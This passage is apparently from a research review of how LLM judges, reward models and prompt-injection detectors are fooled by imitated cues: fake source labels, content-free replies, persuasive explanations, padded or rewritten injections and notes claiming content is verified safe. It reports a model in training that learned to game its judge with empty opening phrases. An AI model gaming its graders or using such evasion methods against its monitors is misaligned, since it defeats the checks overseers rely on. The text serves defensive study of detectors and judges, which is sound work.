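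The difference between the scores is the log-odds of "yes". It ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times* (a probability of about 99.8%) to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer* (about 1%). A logo without the name had a similar but smaller effect.

The model's ranking of eight outlets agreed well with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets (rank correlation 0.88), but with so few outlets the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1. The clearest error was the *Daily Mail*, which the website rates low. The model gave it a log-odds of +1.48, a probability of about 81%, and ranked it above the *Daily Mirror*, which the website rates higher.

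Liao and Cao compared the effects of brand and content by writing two versions of each article with the same facts, one well sourced and one with warning signs of poor reporting. The brand affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the article's quality did. A poor article under a respected brand still scored +1.58, or about 83%.

Liao and Cao take this as evidence that the brand overrides the content, but they asked about the news source, not the article. Someone who thinks *The New York Times* is generally trustworthy could reasonably answer "yes" after reading one bad article in it. The experiment still shows that a pasted masthead can transfer a newspaper's reputation to a page it never published.

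Across seven models, Liao and Cao found that an outlet's name or web domain could override the content, whereas the page layout, a named author and an appeal to authority in the text did not. This selectivity does little to protect the models from imitated cues, because an outlet's name is no harder to copy than a page layout.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring a correct judgement

A model may believe an unreliable source because it wrongly rates the source as reliable, or because it rates the source correctly but doesn't use that rating when it answers. A list of reliable publishers would help with the first problem but not the second.

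In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models over 670,000 trials using Learn2Discern, a benchmark they built. It takes altered answers to questions and attributes them to real news sites whose reliability outside raters have scored. The models changed their answers more for popular sources than for reliable ones, though both effects were small. They also failed to give more weight to claims that were closer to the truth, and outside evidence helped them most when their original answer was already right. Changing the prompt corrected some of these problems.

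The small effects are consistent with the clear preferences that Schuster and colleagues found using fictional people. A model has no prior belief about a fictional person's date of birth, so the label is almost the only information it can use to choose an answer. With questions about the real world, the model can also use what it learned in training, so the label has less influence.

How much credibility a model gives a claim also depends on whether the source suits it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaningless but profound-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study, people in 24 countries had found such statements more credible from the scientist. The models mostly treated them as more credible from the spiritual leader, but generally switched to the scientist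 when Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how widely it applies.

In another experiment, the prompt contained a log of weekly river forecasts by two villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10 times out of 20. All six models gave a new forecast 16 to 41 points more credence when it came from the better forecaster. Five of them extended that trust to his views on the natural causes of village events, such as a fever, but hardly at all to his views on spirits. This is a sensible use of a track record, but it relies on the log being genuine, and the log in the experiment was just text in the prompt.

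### The same answers with their labels swapped

The cleanest test of whether source labels sway an LLM judge is to swap the labels on two answers and ask for the verdict again. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge*. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. A sentence in the prompt attributed each text to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source, but all the labels were made up.

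GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62% of the ELI5 pairs when the prompt attributed it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 44%. The authors call this 18-point difference the verdict shift rate. Verdicts that moved towards the expert label cancel out those that moved away from it, so the share of individual verdicts that changed could be higher.

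With "human" in place of "expert", the shift fell to 7 points. Comparisons of the other labels gave an order of preference of expert, human, language model, then unknown. The evidence for much of this order is thin. The researchers tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on ELI5, and only against "unknown", so no judge had to choose between answers labelled "expert" and "human". The preference for "language model" over "unknown" was 4 or 5 points, a net change of four or five verdicts in each set of 100.

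*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more labels, such as whether the author was educated. Both studies also used labels that dated a text to 1950 or 2025. Human labels shifted the ELI5 verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 6 points each. The effects were often larger for stories, where quality is more a matter of taste. The table gives the results for stories, with shifts in percentage points.

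| Judge | Human over language model | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated | Reasons that mention the human or model label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 | 0% |

Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects in no consistent direction. Nearly all of the larger study's figures for GPT-4o match those in the earlier paper, so it isn't an independent replication for that model. Newer models have superseded all six judges.

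Each judge also had to give a short reason for its choice. No reason in the 2025 study mentioned a label, and at most 2% in the 2026 study mentioned who or what had written the text. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity or completeness, so someone checking their reasons would see little or no sign that the labels had mattered.

Mentioning a label isn't a reliable sign that a judge used it. On the factual questions, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3 235B's reasons, but swapping that label changed its choices by only 3 points. To find out whether a label affects a judge, one has to change the label and compare the verdicts.

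### Replies with no content

An LLM judge can also accept a reply that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed this while training a language model to solve problems (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each reply with a reference answer and rewarded the model if the two matched. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only the kind of phrase that opens a solution, and the judge kept marking these phrases correct.

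Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies on a range of judges. Some were opening phrases in various languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The five datasets of problems ranged from school arithmetic to general reasoning. Since none of the replies contained an answer, every acceptance was false. The table shows the false acceptance rate averaged over all replies and datasets, and the highest rate for any one reply on any one dataset.

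| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An opening phrase is plausibly a shortcut, since it normally comes before a full solution, but that doesn't explain why Claude 4 Sonnet's highest rate was for a blank space. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the reply and the reference answer, Qwen2.5 72B's average rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been checking whether the reference answer fitted the question, and paying little attention to the reply. On the two datasets of general questions, removing the question lowered the rate from 51.4% to 4.9% on one, but only from 62.3%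 to 50.1% on the other.

Asking a judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was an unreliable defence. It lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The last two judges in the table are versions of Qwen2.5 7B that researchers trained for this kind of marking. Multi-sub RM, from earlier work, was trained on 160,000 marked replies. To make Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 replies cut off after their first sentence, all marked wrong. None of the ten test replies was among them. Master-RM agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't just learned to reject everything.

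The comparison with Multi-sub RM suggests that ordinary training in marking accounted for most of the drop in the average rate, which fell from 12.6% to 1.1% with that training and to 0.1% with the cut-off replies added. Those replies made more difference to the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Automated searches have since found many more content-free replies, and Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report in *AdvJudge-Zero* that some also fool Master-RM. Newer models have superseded the general-purpose judges in the table, which include o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

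### Explanations that make wrong answers acceptable

More recent judges can still be misled by a plausible argument for a wrong answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The judges saw the image and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation, but had no reference answer. On average they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, and about 29 to 30% of the same answers with one. Arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better than plain explanations.

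The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers, with the rate falling from 23.3% to about 12%. Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory to separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right from wrong:

ability: d′ = z(R_wrong) − z(R_correct)

strictness: c = ½ [z(R_wrong) + z(R_correct)]

Here R_wrong and R_correct are the shares of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The explanations lowered c by about 0.4 on average but left d′ roughly unchanged. Their effect was much like that of lowering the threshold in the bank's voice check, which lets in more genuine and more false inputs. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so the problem was hard to see from accuracy alone.

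Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' results, because their filler replaced the answer instead of accompanying it. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often when explanations accompanied them, although Luna was misled on a separate set of images.

### Comments claiming that code is safe

Some false assurances have little effect on language models. *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* (Thornton, 2026) tested models that look for security flaws in programs. An attacker can write anything in a program's comments without changing how the program runs, and Thornton planted comments claiming that somebody had already audited the code. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), these comments did not significantly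 change the verdicts of eight models.

This is evidence that models don't accept every claim of authority. A reviewer can check the code for flaws regardless of the comments, whereas Schuster and colleagues' models had no way to check a fictional date of birth. However, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small effect, and a claim about an audit is only one kind of comment. *ALIBI* (2026) reports that comments tailored to the code consistently led such reviewers to drop correct warnings.

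Cai and colleagues found a similar contrast between generic text and a specific argument. A specific argument gives the model a reason to reinterpret its input, which may be why it works even when the model could check the claim independently.

### When is it reasonable to rely on a source label?

Few readers can check a casualty figure or an election result themselves, so they rely on labels that show who published it, usually with good reason. A language model's preference for certain sources is therefore not automatically a flaw. Whether it is one depends on how often the label accompanies true claims, including cases where someone forged the label.

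Suppose claims that really come from a government agency are right 95% of the time and anonymous claims 60% of the time. The two disagree, and one of them must be right. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the agency are

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 13 to 1

Now suppose that half of all claims with the agency's label are forgeries, and that every forged claim is false. Claims with the label are then right only 47.5% of the time, and the odds become

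(0.475 × 0.40) / (0.525 × 0.60) ≈ 0.6 to 1

The anonymous claim is now more likely to be true. With these invented numbers, following the label stops helping once about 37% of its uses are forged.

Forged labels may be rare overall but still common where sources disagree. Attackers forge an agency's label to support false claims, not to repeat what the agency has already published, and false claims are the most likely to conflict with other sources. A model that learned from ordinary text how reliable a label is could therefore trust it too much when sources disagree.

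An expert's name gives a judge some evidence that a factual answer is correct, particularly if the judge can't check the answer. It is much weaker evidence about which of two stories is better written. When contestants write their own labels, the label is hardly evidence at all, because a contestant with a bad answer can type "expert" as easily as one with a good answer. A note saying that editors have verified the label doesn't help if the contestant can type the note too.

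A source label is easiest to exploit when it appears in the same text as the claim it supports. A search tool has the address of each page it fetches, so it can supply the source itself and ignore any other name on the page. But a correct address shows only where the text was published. If strangers can post on a respected website, their claims will carry its genuine address, much as malicious packages on PyPI gained credibility from someone else's repository.

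## Can a second classifier detect the imitation?

A language model can mistake the text of a web page for its user's instructions, so many developers add a second classifier, called a detector, to look for prompt injections before the main model acts on what it has read. The detector is also a trust classifier, and it learns from examples in which certain words and formats accompany attacks. It can therefore miss an injection that lacks those cues or flag harmless text that has them.

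### Three designs

The most common design uses a separate text classifier, usually a small language model with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, to estimate the probability that each tool output contains an injection. If the probability reaches a threshold, the software drops the output or stops the task. The classifier doesn't need access to the main model, so a developer can add it to any product.

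A probe uses the main model's activations. Unlike the role probes described earlier, which estimate which source a model attributes a passage to, an injection probe estimates whether the model has just read injected text. It adds very little compute because the model produces the activations anyway, but only someone with access to them can use it. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

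The third design is a confidence check, which suits programs that ask a language model to choose from a fixed list of labels. The model gives each label a probability, and the check raises an alarm when the highest one is low. The idea is that an injection pulls the model towards one label while the rest of the input pulls it towards another. The check adds almost no computation, but it doesn't apply to an agent that writes emails or browses the web.

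### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose one input in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections and flags 1% of harmless inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 contain injections, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. If it flags 20% of harmless inputs instead, it raises 19,980 false alarms, and about 0.5% of its alarms are real.

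In general, if π is the share of inputs with an injection, D the share of injections that the detector catches and F the share of harmless inputs that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When π is small, F matters much more than D. In the example with 1% false alarms, catching every injection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, but halving the false alarms would raise it to 16%.

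Injection rates vary by source. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. Kale and Vishwanath assume a rate of 1% in their cost estimates, which they note is close to an estimate for résumés. The table applies the formula to these rates, assuming 95% detection.

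| Inputs with an injection | Real alarms if 1% of harmless inputs are flagged | Real alarms if 20% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 4.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.004% |

The web figure may understate or overstate how often agents encounter malicious injections. A search for known phrases misses injections that use other words, and attackers put their text where they expect an agent to read it, so the pages an agent visits aren't a random sample. But many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are defensive, such as notices telling AI systems not to copy a page. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections in their full collection, which includes two further sources, were attempts to extract secrets or other hidden information.

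The search also shows that wording alone is a poor way to identify an attack. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied three features that might make a defence refuse harmless text: its position in the prompt, words common in attacks, and an unfamiliar topic.

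Li and colleagues tested the effect of position in the prompt on language models that developers had fine-tuned to resist injections, not on separate detectors. The training data for such defences often places the attack late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted refusals. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place. Without the defence, the figures were 0.5% and 4%. Mistral, another open model, refused 1% and 90% with a different defence, SecAlign.

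Researchers tested five separate detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing trigger words, which are words that often appear in attacks. One detector, LakeraGuard, flagged 58.5% of these prompts but only 9.1% of a set of ordinary safe ones. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the trigger words because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. Comparing the same prompts with and without the trigger words is a fairer test.

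| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged, with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms and more than half of ProtectAI v2's, but less than a fifth of LakeraGuard's. FMOPS and Deepset also flagged about 65% of ordinary safe prompts, so they would be of little use even without the trigger words.

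The evidence on topic is weaker. The defended models scored lower on exam questions, which are unlike the data used to train the defences. But most of the reported averages equal the scores on the two-question prompts, so the drop in scores includes refusals caused by position.

### Good scores on the wrong inputs

An agent's detector mostly screens tool outputs, such as calendar entries and payment records, which look quite different from the prompts in many test sets. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, therefore tested 15 detectors on outputs from AgentDojo, a simulation of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo provides for each task, with no injection and no language model, so every output was certain to be harmless.

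For injections, Liu used AgentDojo's own attacks and BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and answers about code with planted instructions. Liu also added attacks to product names in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The table shows five of the detectors, with false alarms measured at each detector's default threshold and detection rates at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless inputs in the same set.

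| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | BIPIA injections caught | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
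| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. It gave a message confirming a password change a probability of 1.00 of being an injection. A task usually involves several outputs, and one false alarm stops it, so flagging 29.5% of outputs would stop about 60% of tasks. Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs, both built for agents, raised hardly any false alarms on tool outputs but missed most BIPIA injections.

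Formatting caused many of PIGuard's false alarms. On a related set of AgentDojo outputs, Liu removed the field names and left only the values. False alarms at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of injections caught fell only slightly, from 74.3% to 73.1%.

The detectors' training data help explain the rankings. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks used in the test. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine, so having seen the attack text gave it no advantage when the text appeared inside tool outputs. Liu found none of the test attacks in the training data for Horizon-Labs, whose developers had trained it on other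 instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. Only these two detectors have enough public training data for such a check.

Even the better detectors missed many injections of some kinds. Some BIPIA injections contain instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. No detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of these.

### What a probe picks up besides the injection

Developers usually train an injection probe on simulated conversations in which an agent is attacked. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same conversations. The two sets also differ in how far along the conversation is and how much text the agent has just read.

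To see how much those differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, four describing position in the conversation and three describing text length. It had no access to the words or the model's activations, yet it reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on AgentDojo conversations with six open models. The usual probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 when tested in applications they had seen in training. A high score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a probe detects injections.

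Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, and with a "look-alike", a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also trained a new probe with clean twins and look-alikes among its negative examples, to remove the shortcuts. The table shows the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

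| Text | Usual probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Usual probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the new training data removed most of the false alarms with almost no downside. In unfamiliar ones, the new probe missed many more attacks that lacked the usual formatting. The default threshold explains part of this, since the new probe gives lower scores overall in unfamiliar applications. But when Kale and Vishwanath set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of the unfamiliar application's normal outputs, the usual probe still did better, flagging 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared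 with 74% for the new one. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the usual probe flagged 80% and the new one 82%.

Removing the shortcuts is clearly worthwhile in a product that the training data cover. If each alarm triggers a follow-up check that takes one second, the usual probe at its default threshold would require about 88 hours of checking per million outputs, and the new one about 21. In an unfamiliar product, a developer would have to measure how many attacks the new probe misses before deciding.

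The shortcut comes from the data, not from the use of activations. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text classifier on the same examples, and it flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications. When its training data included clean twins and look-alikes, it flagged 4%.

### Missed attacks with very safe scores

Sending uncertain cases to a person catches more attacks only if the detector is uncertain about the attacks it misses. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tests whether this holds for ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept fixed for other kinds of attack.

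The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. But the detectors always gave the attacks they missed a high probability of being harmless, averaging between 0.99 and 1.00. This is partly because the thresholds were so low, between 0.004 and 0.028, that any missed attack had to have a probability of being harmless above 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this, and reports that the average attack probability of the missed attacks was 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold. A rule that refers only borderline cases to a person would therefore let most of the missed attacks through.

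A detector can appear well calibrated by the usual measure but be poorly calibrated on attacks. When the larger Prompt Guard 2 was tested on a set of documents, some with planted scams and misinformation, the average gap between predicted and actual rates of attack was 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The overall gap was small because most of the documents were harmless, and the detector was right about most of those.

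Ordinary text around an injection can also hide it from a classifier, much as good words hide spam. Biswas placed mildly worded instructions in 600 characters of meaningless padding, and ProtectAI v2 gave them an average attack probability of 0.600. The average was only 0.007 when the instructions were in a coherent document of the same length. An attacker who plants an instruction in a real email or web page doesn't have to write the surrounding text.

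### A note from the editors

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested confidence checks on language models that sorted news articles into world, sport, business, or science and technology. They ended each article with a note claiming that editors had verified that it belonged to a particular wrong category. In a second version of the note, they also asserted that the category was certain and asked for full probability.

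The check raised an alarm when the probability of the chosen category fell below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 5 of 100 unaltered articles would trigger an alarm. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the attacker's category on 200 other articles, excluding those the model had already put in that category, and how many of these changes the check missed.

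| Model | Answers flipped by the plain note | Flips missed | Answers flipped by the note claiming certainty | Flips missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Confidence helped distinguish flipped answers from unaltered ones, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.91 for the plain note and 0.70 to 0.79 for the note claiming certainty. The check still missed many flipped answers.

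Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to its answers on 94 of 100 unaltered articles, and between 0.5 and 0.7 on the six that are hard to classify. An injection then produces a wrong answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.80. That answer is less confident than 94 of the 100 unaltered ones, which would give an AUC of 0.94. But a detector that flags low-confidence answers needs a threshold below 0.7 to raise at most five false alarms, so it misses the wrong answer. The AUC is high because it mostly reflects the easy articles, even though the hardest ones determine the threshold.

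The real thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.70. The classifier gave one sports article a probability of 1.00 for sport without the note and 0.80 for world news with it. The drop in confidence is obvious when the two results are side by side, but a program that receives only the altered article cannot make that comparison.

The figures for the plain note are imprecise, with 95% intervals for the share of flips missed ranging from 21% to 100% across the three models. The result for the note claiming certainty is much firmer. In another run that set the threshold differently, the check still missed 92 to 96% of those flips. Telling the models to disregard instructions in the articles might have reduced the number of flips, but none of the prompts did this.

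Using a second model didn't help either. When the note claiming certainty led one model to choose the wrong category, another model given the same article chose the same wrong category 99 to 100% of the time.

### A detector as one layer

A detector is more useful as a first filter than as the only defence. If an alarm triggers a slower check by a larger language model instead of stopping the task, a false alarm takes about a second of computing. A million harmless outputs would need less than three hours of extra checking at a 1% false alarm rate, and about 55 hours at 20%. The higher rate may still be practical, but it loses much of the benefit of a filter.

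A second classifier helps most when it fails on different inputs from the first. Biswas added a sentence to about 210 injections, telling any classifier that the content was verified safe. An LLM judge then missed 81% of them, up from 71%. But the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 4%, down from 56%, and ProtectAI v2 missed 19%, down from 68%. The added sentence was itself the kind of instruction common in attacks, so the text classifiers flagged more of the injections. This was a side effect of their reliance on surface cues, but it means that a false assurance aimed at an LLM judge could help a text classifier in front of it catch the attack.

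Rewriting an attack to evade a detector can make the attack less effective. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections as innocuous prose and kept whichever of four versions of each the detector scored as safest. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model then missed 99% of them, up from 59%, but their success rate against a small Qwen model fell from 38% to 15%.

Of the full set of about 210 original injections, 23% both got past this detector and worked on the same Qwen model. The rewriting therefore seems to have gained the attacker nothing overall, although the two sets of injections weren't identical. An attacker who can test more than four versions and check that each still works would probably do better.

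## How is robustness to imitated cues tested?

An ordinary test measures how often a detector is right about inputs that resemble its training data. To test how it handles copied cues, researchers have to change the cue, the source of the data or the attacker. A detector can do well on one of these tests and fail another.

The two-cue classifier from the earlier calculation shows how much test results can differ. Its intended cue is right 90% of the time and its shortcut 98% of the time, and at a threshold of 50% the classifier always follows the shortcut. The table shows the results that four tests would give.

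| Test inputs | Genuine inputs accepted | Fakes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98% | 98% |
| Shortcut removed from every input | 90% | 90% |
| Genuine-looking shortcut added to every fake | 98% | 0% |
| Shortcut swapped between the classes | 2% | 2% |

When the shortcut is removed, the classifier has to rely on the intended cue alone, and its accuracy falls by only 8 points. The classifier always accepts someone who copies the shortcut, but a team that ran just this test might miss that and think it fairly safe.

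### Training on the cue alone

The easiest test is to give a small classifier only the suspected cue. Müller and colleagues did this with the length of the opening silence, and Kale and Vishwanath did it with seven numbers describing position and length. If the small classifier does better than guessing, the cue predicts the label in that dataset.

A full detector may still ignore the cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which a second sound accompanied the target sound, and compared them with classifiers trained on clean recordings. The results suggested that the classifiers had learned the shortcut for four pairs of sounds, such as birds and wind, but not for dogs and clocks, even though those training recordings also contained the cue.

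### Removing, adding and swapping a cue

Researchers can test whether a detector's accuracy depends on a cue by removing the cue from the test data, as they did with silence and JPEG compression. But the edit can also remove real evidence or produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Researchers can partly control for this by retraining the detector on edited data, or by making an equally large edit that leaves the cue intact.

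Adding the imitated cue to untrusted inputs is the test closest to what an attacker does. The genuine inputs and the threshold should stay unchanged, because a bank, for example, can't choose a new threshold for an attack it doesn't know about. The test measures the false acceptance rate for one particular imitation, and a better imitation might be accepted more often.

Researchers can learn different things depending on which class they edit. *Beyond Silence* (2024), a study of voice-spoofing detectors, edits only one class at a time, either genuine or fake recordings, in either training or testing, which gives four combinations. Suppose that adding noise makes genuine speech look fake but doesn't affect the fakes. A bank would reject real customers on noisy lines, but an attacker would gain nothing. Researchers who added noise to everything and reported one error rate couldn't tell this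 from a security problem. Editing one class in training instead tests whether the detector learns a shortcut that the researchers planted.

Swapping the cue makes it conflict with all the other evidence. A detector that mostly follows the cue then does worse than guessing, which ordinary damage from editing can't easily explain. Swapping the system and user text exposed a shortcut in Llama 3 this way. Some cues can't be swapped, such as a valid signature, which becomes invalid when moved to another program.

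### Telling dependence from damage

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether an edit worsened a voice-spoofing detector's performance by disturbing a shortcut or by destroying real evidence.

Three kinds of influence can affect a speech recording. Intrinsic artefacts are traces left by speech synthesis itself, such as oddities in the phase of the sound wave. Pipeline artefacts come from incidental choices by whoever made the fakes, such as how much silence to keep. Channel effects, such as telephone compression, are unrelated to whether the speech is genuine.

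They define a detector as dependent on a shortcut if a pipeline artefact predicts the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation varies with that artefact even among recordings with the same intrinsic artefacts. A new channel can reduce almost any detector's accuracy, so a drop on telephone calls doesn't by itself indicate a shortcut.

Rubio and colleagues checked the first condition by comparing eleven acoustic measurements between genuine and fake recordings. Measurements of silence differed strongly between the two in ASVspoof 2019, less so in the 2021 edition, and hardly at all in the evaluation part of ASVspoof 5, whose organisers had trimmed the silence. They still differ in the training part of ASVspoof 5.

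For the second condition, they made 13 edits to the test recordings:

- Four edits added four seconds of digital silence or white noise at the start or end.
- Four removed part of the spectrum (0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz) or reduced the sampling rate to 8 kHz.
- Five added background noise at one of three strengths or rescaled the peak volume to one of two levels.

One study applied each edit to the fake recordings alone and then to both fake and real ones. Adding silence outside the speech leaves the speech intact, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the detector depends on silence. A drop after cutting a band of frequencies is more ambiguous, because the band may contain artefacts intrinsic to fake speech. Comparing detectors helps, since removing real evidence should lower the accuracy of them all, while disturbing a shortcut should mainly affect those that learned it.

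The study trained one design, a classifier on top of the speech model XLS-R, in five ways. The training data were ASVspoof 2019, alone or with ASVspoof 5. Standard augmentation added distortion and noise to the training recordings, while a broader version also trimmed silence and simulated telephone compression. In one set-up, XLS-R stayed frozen during training.

Rubio and colleagues measured a weighted cost of false acceptances and false rejections, similar to the bank's cost in the first section. They chose each threshold on the unedited test data, kept it fixed, and reported

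relative change = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before

The table shows the effect of adding digital silence to the start of the ASVspoof 2019 fakes. The last column is calculated from the other two figures.

| Training | Cost before | Relative change | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, standard augmentation, XLS-R frozen | 0.109 | +1.43 | about 0.26 |
| 2019 data, standard augmentation | 0.004 | +63.73 | about 0.26 |
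| 2019 data, broader augmentation | 0.203 | +0.49 | about 0.30 |
| Both datasets, standard augmentation | 0.006 | +15.60 | about 0.10 |
| Both datasets, broader augmentation | 0.261 | −0.22 | about 0.20 |

The second detector's cost rose to about 65 times its original value. Only the fakes had changed, so the increase came entirely from fakes that the detector now accepted. Rubio and colleagues conclude that silence is the main shortcut and that the broader augmentation, which trims silence, removed the dependence on it.

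The relative figures exaggerate the contrast because two detectors started from a cost close to zero. After the edit, the second detector still had a slightly lower cost than the third, which hardly reacted to silence. The fourth had the lowest cost even though it clearly depended on silence. A buyer worried about this attack would care more about the last column than the relative change.

The broader augmentation didn't make every detector robust to padding either. When white noise preceded both genuine and fake recordings, the last detector's cost rose from 0.261 to about 0.91.

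The length of the padding is also a problem. The detector takes in about 4.04 seconds of sound, and the padding lasts 4 seconds. If the software simply kept the start of each padded recording, the detector received almost none of the speech, and the paper doesn't discuss this. Padding at the end avoids the problem and still raised the second detector's cost to about 45 times its original value, so the dependence is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

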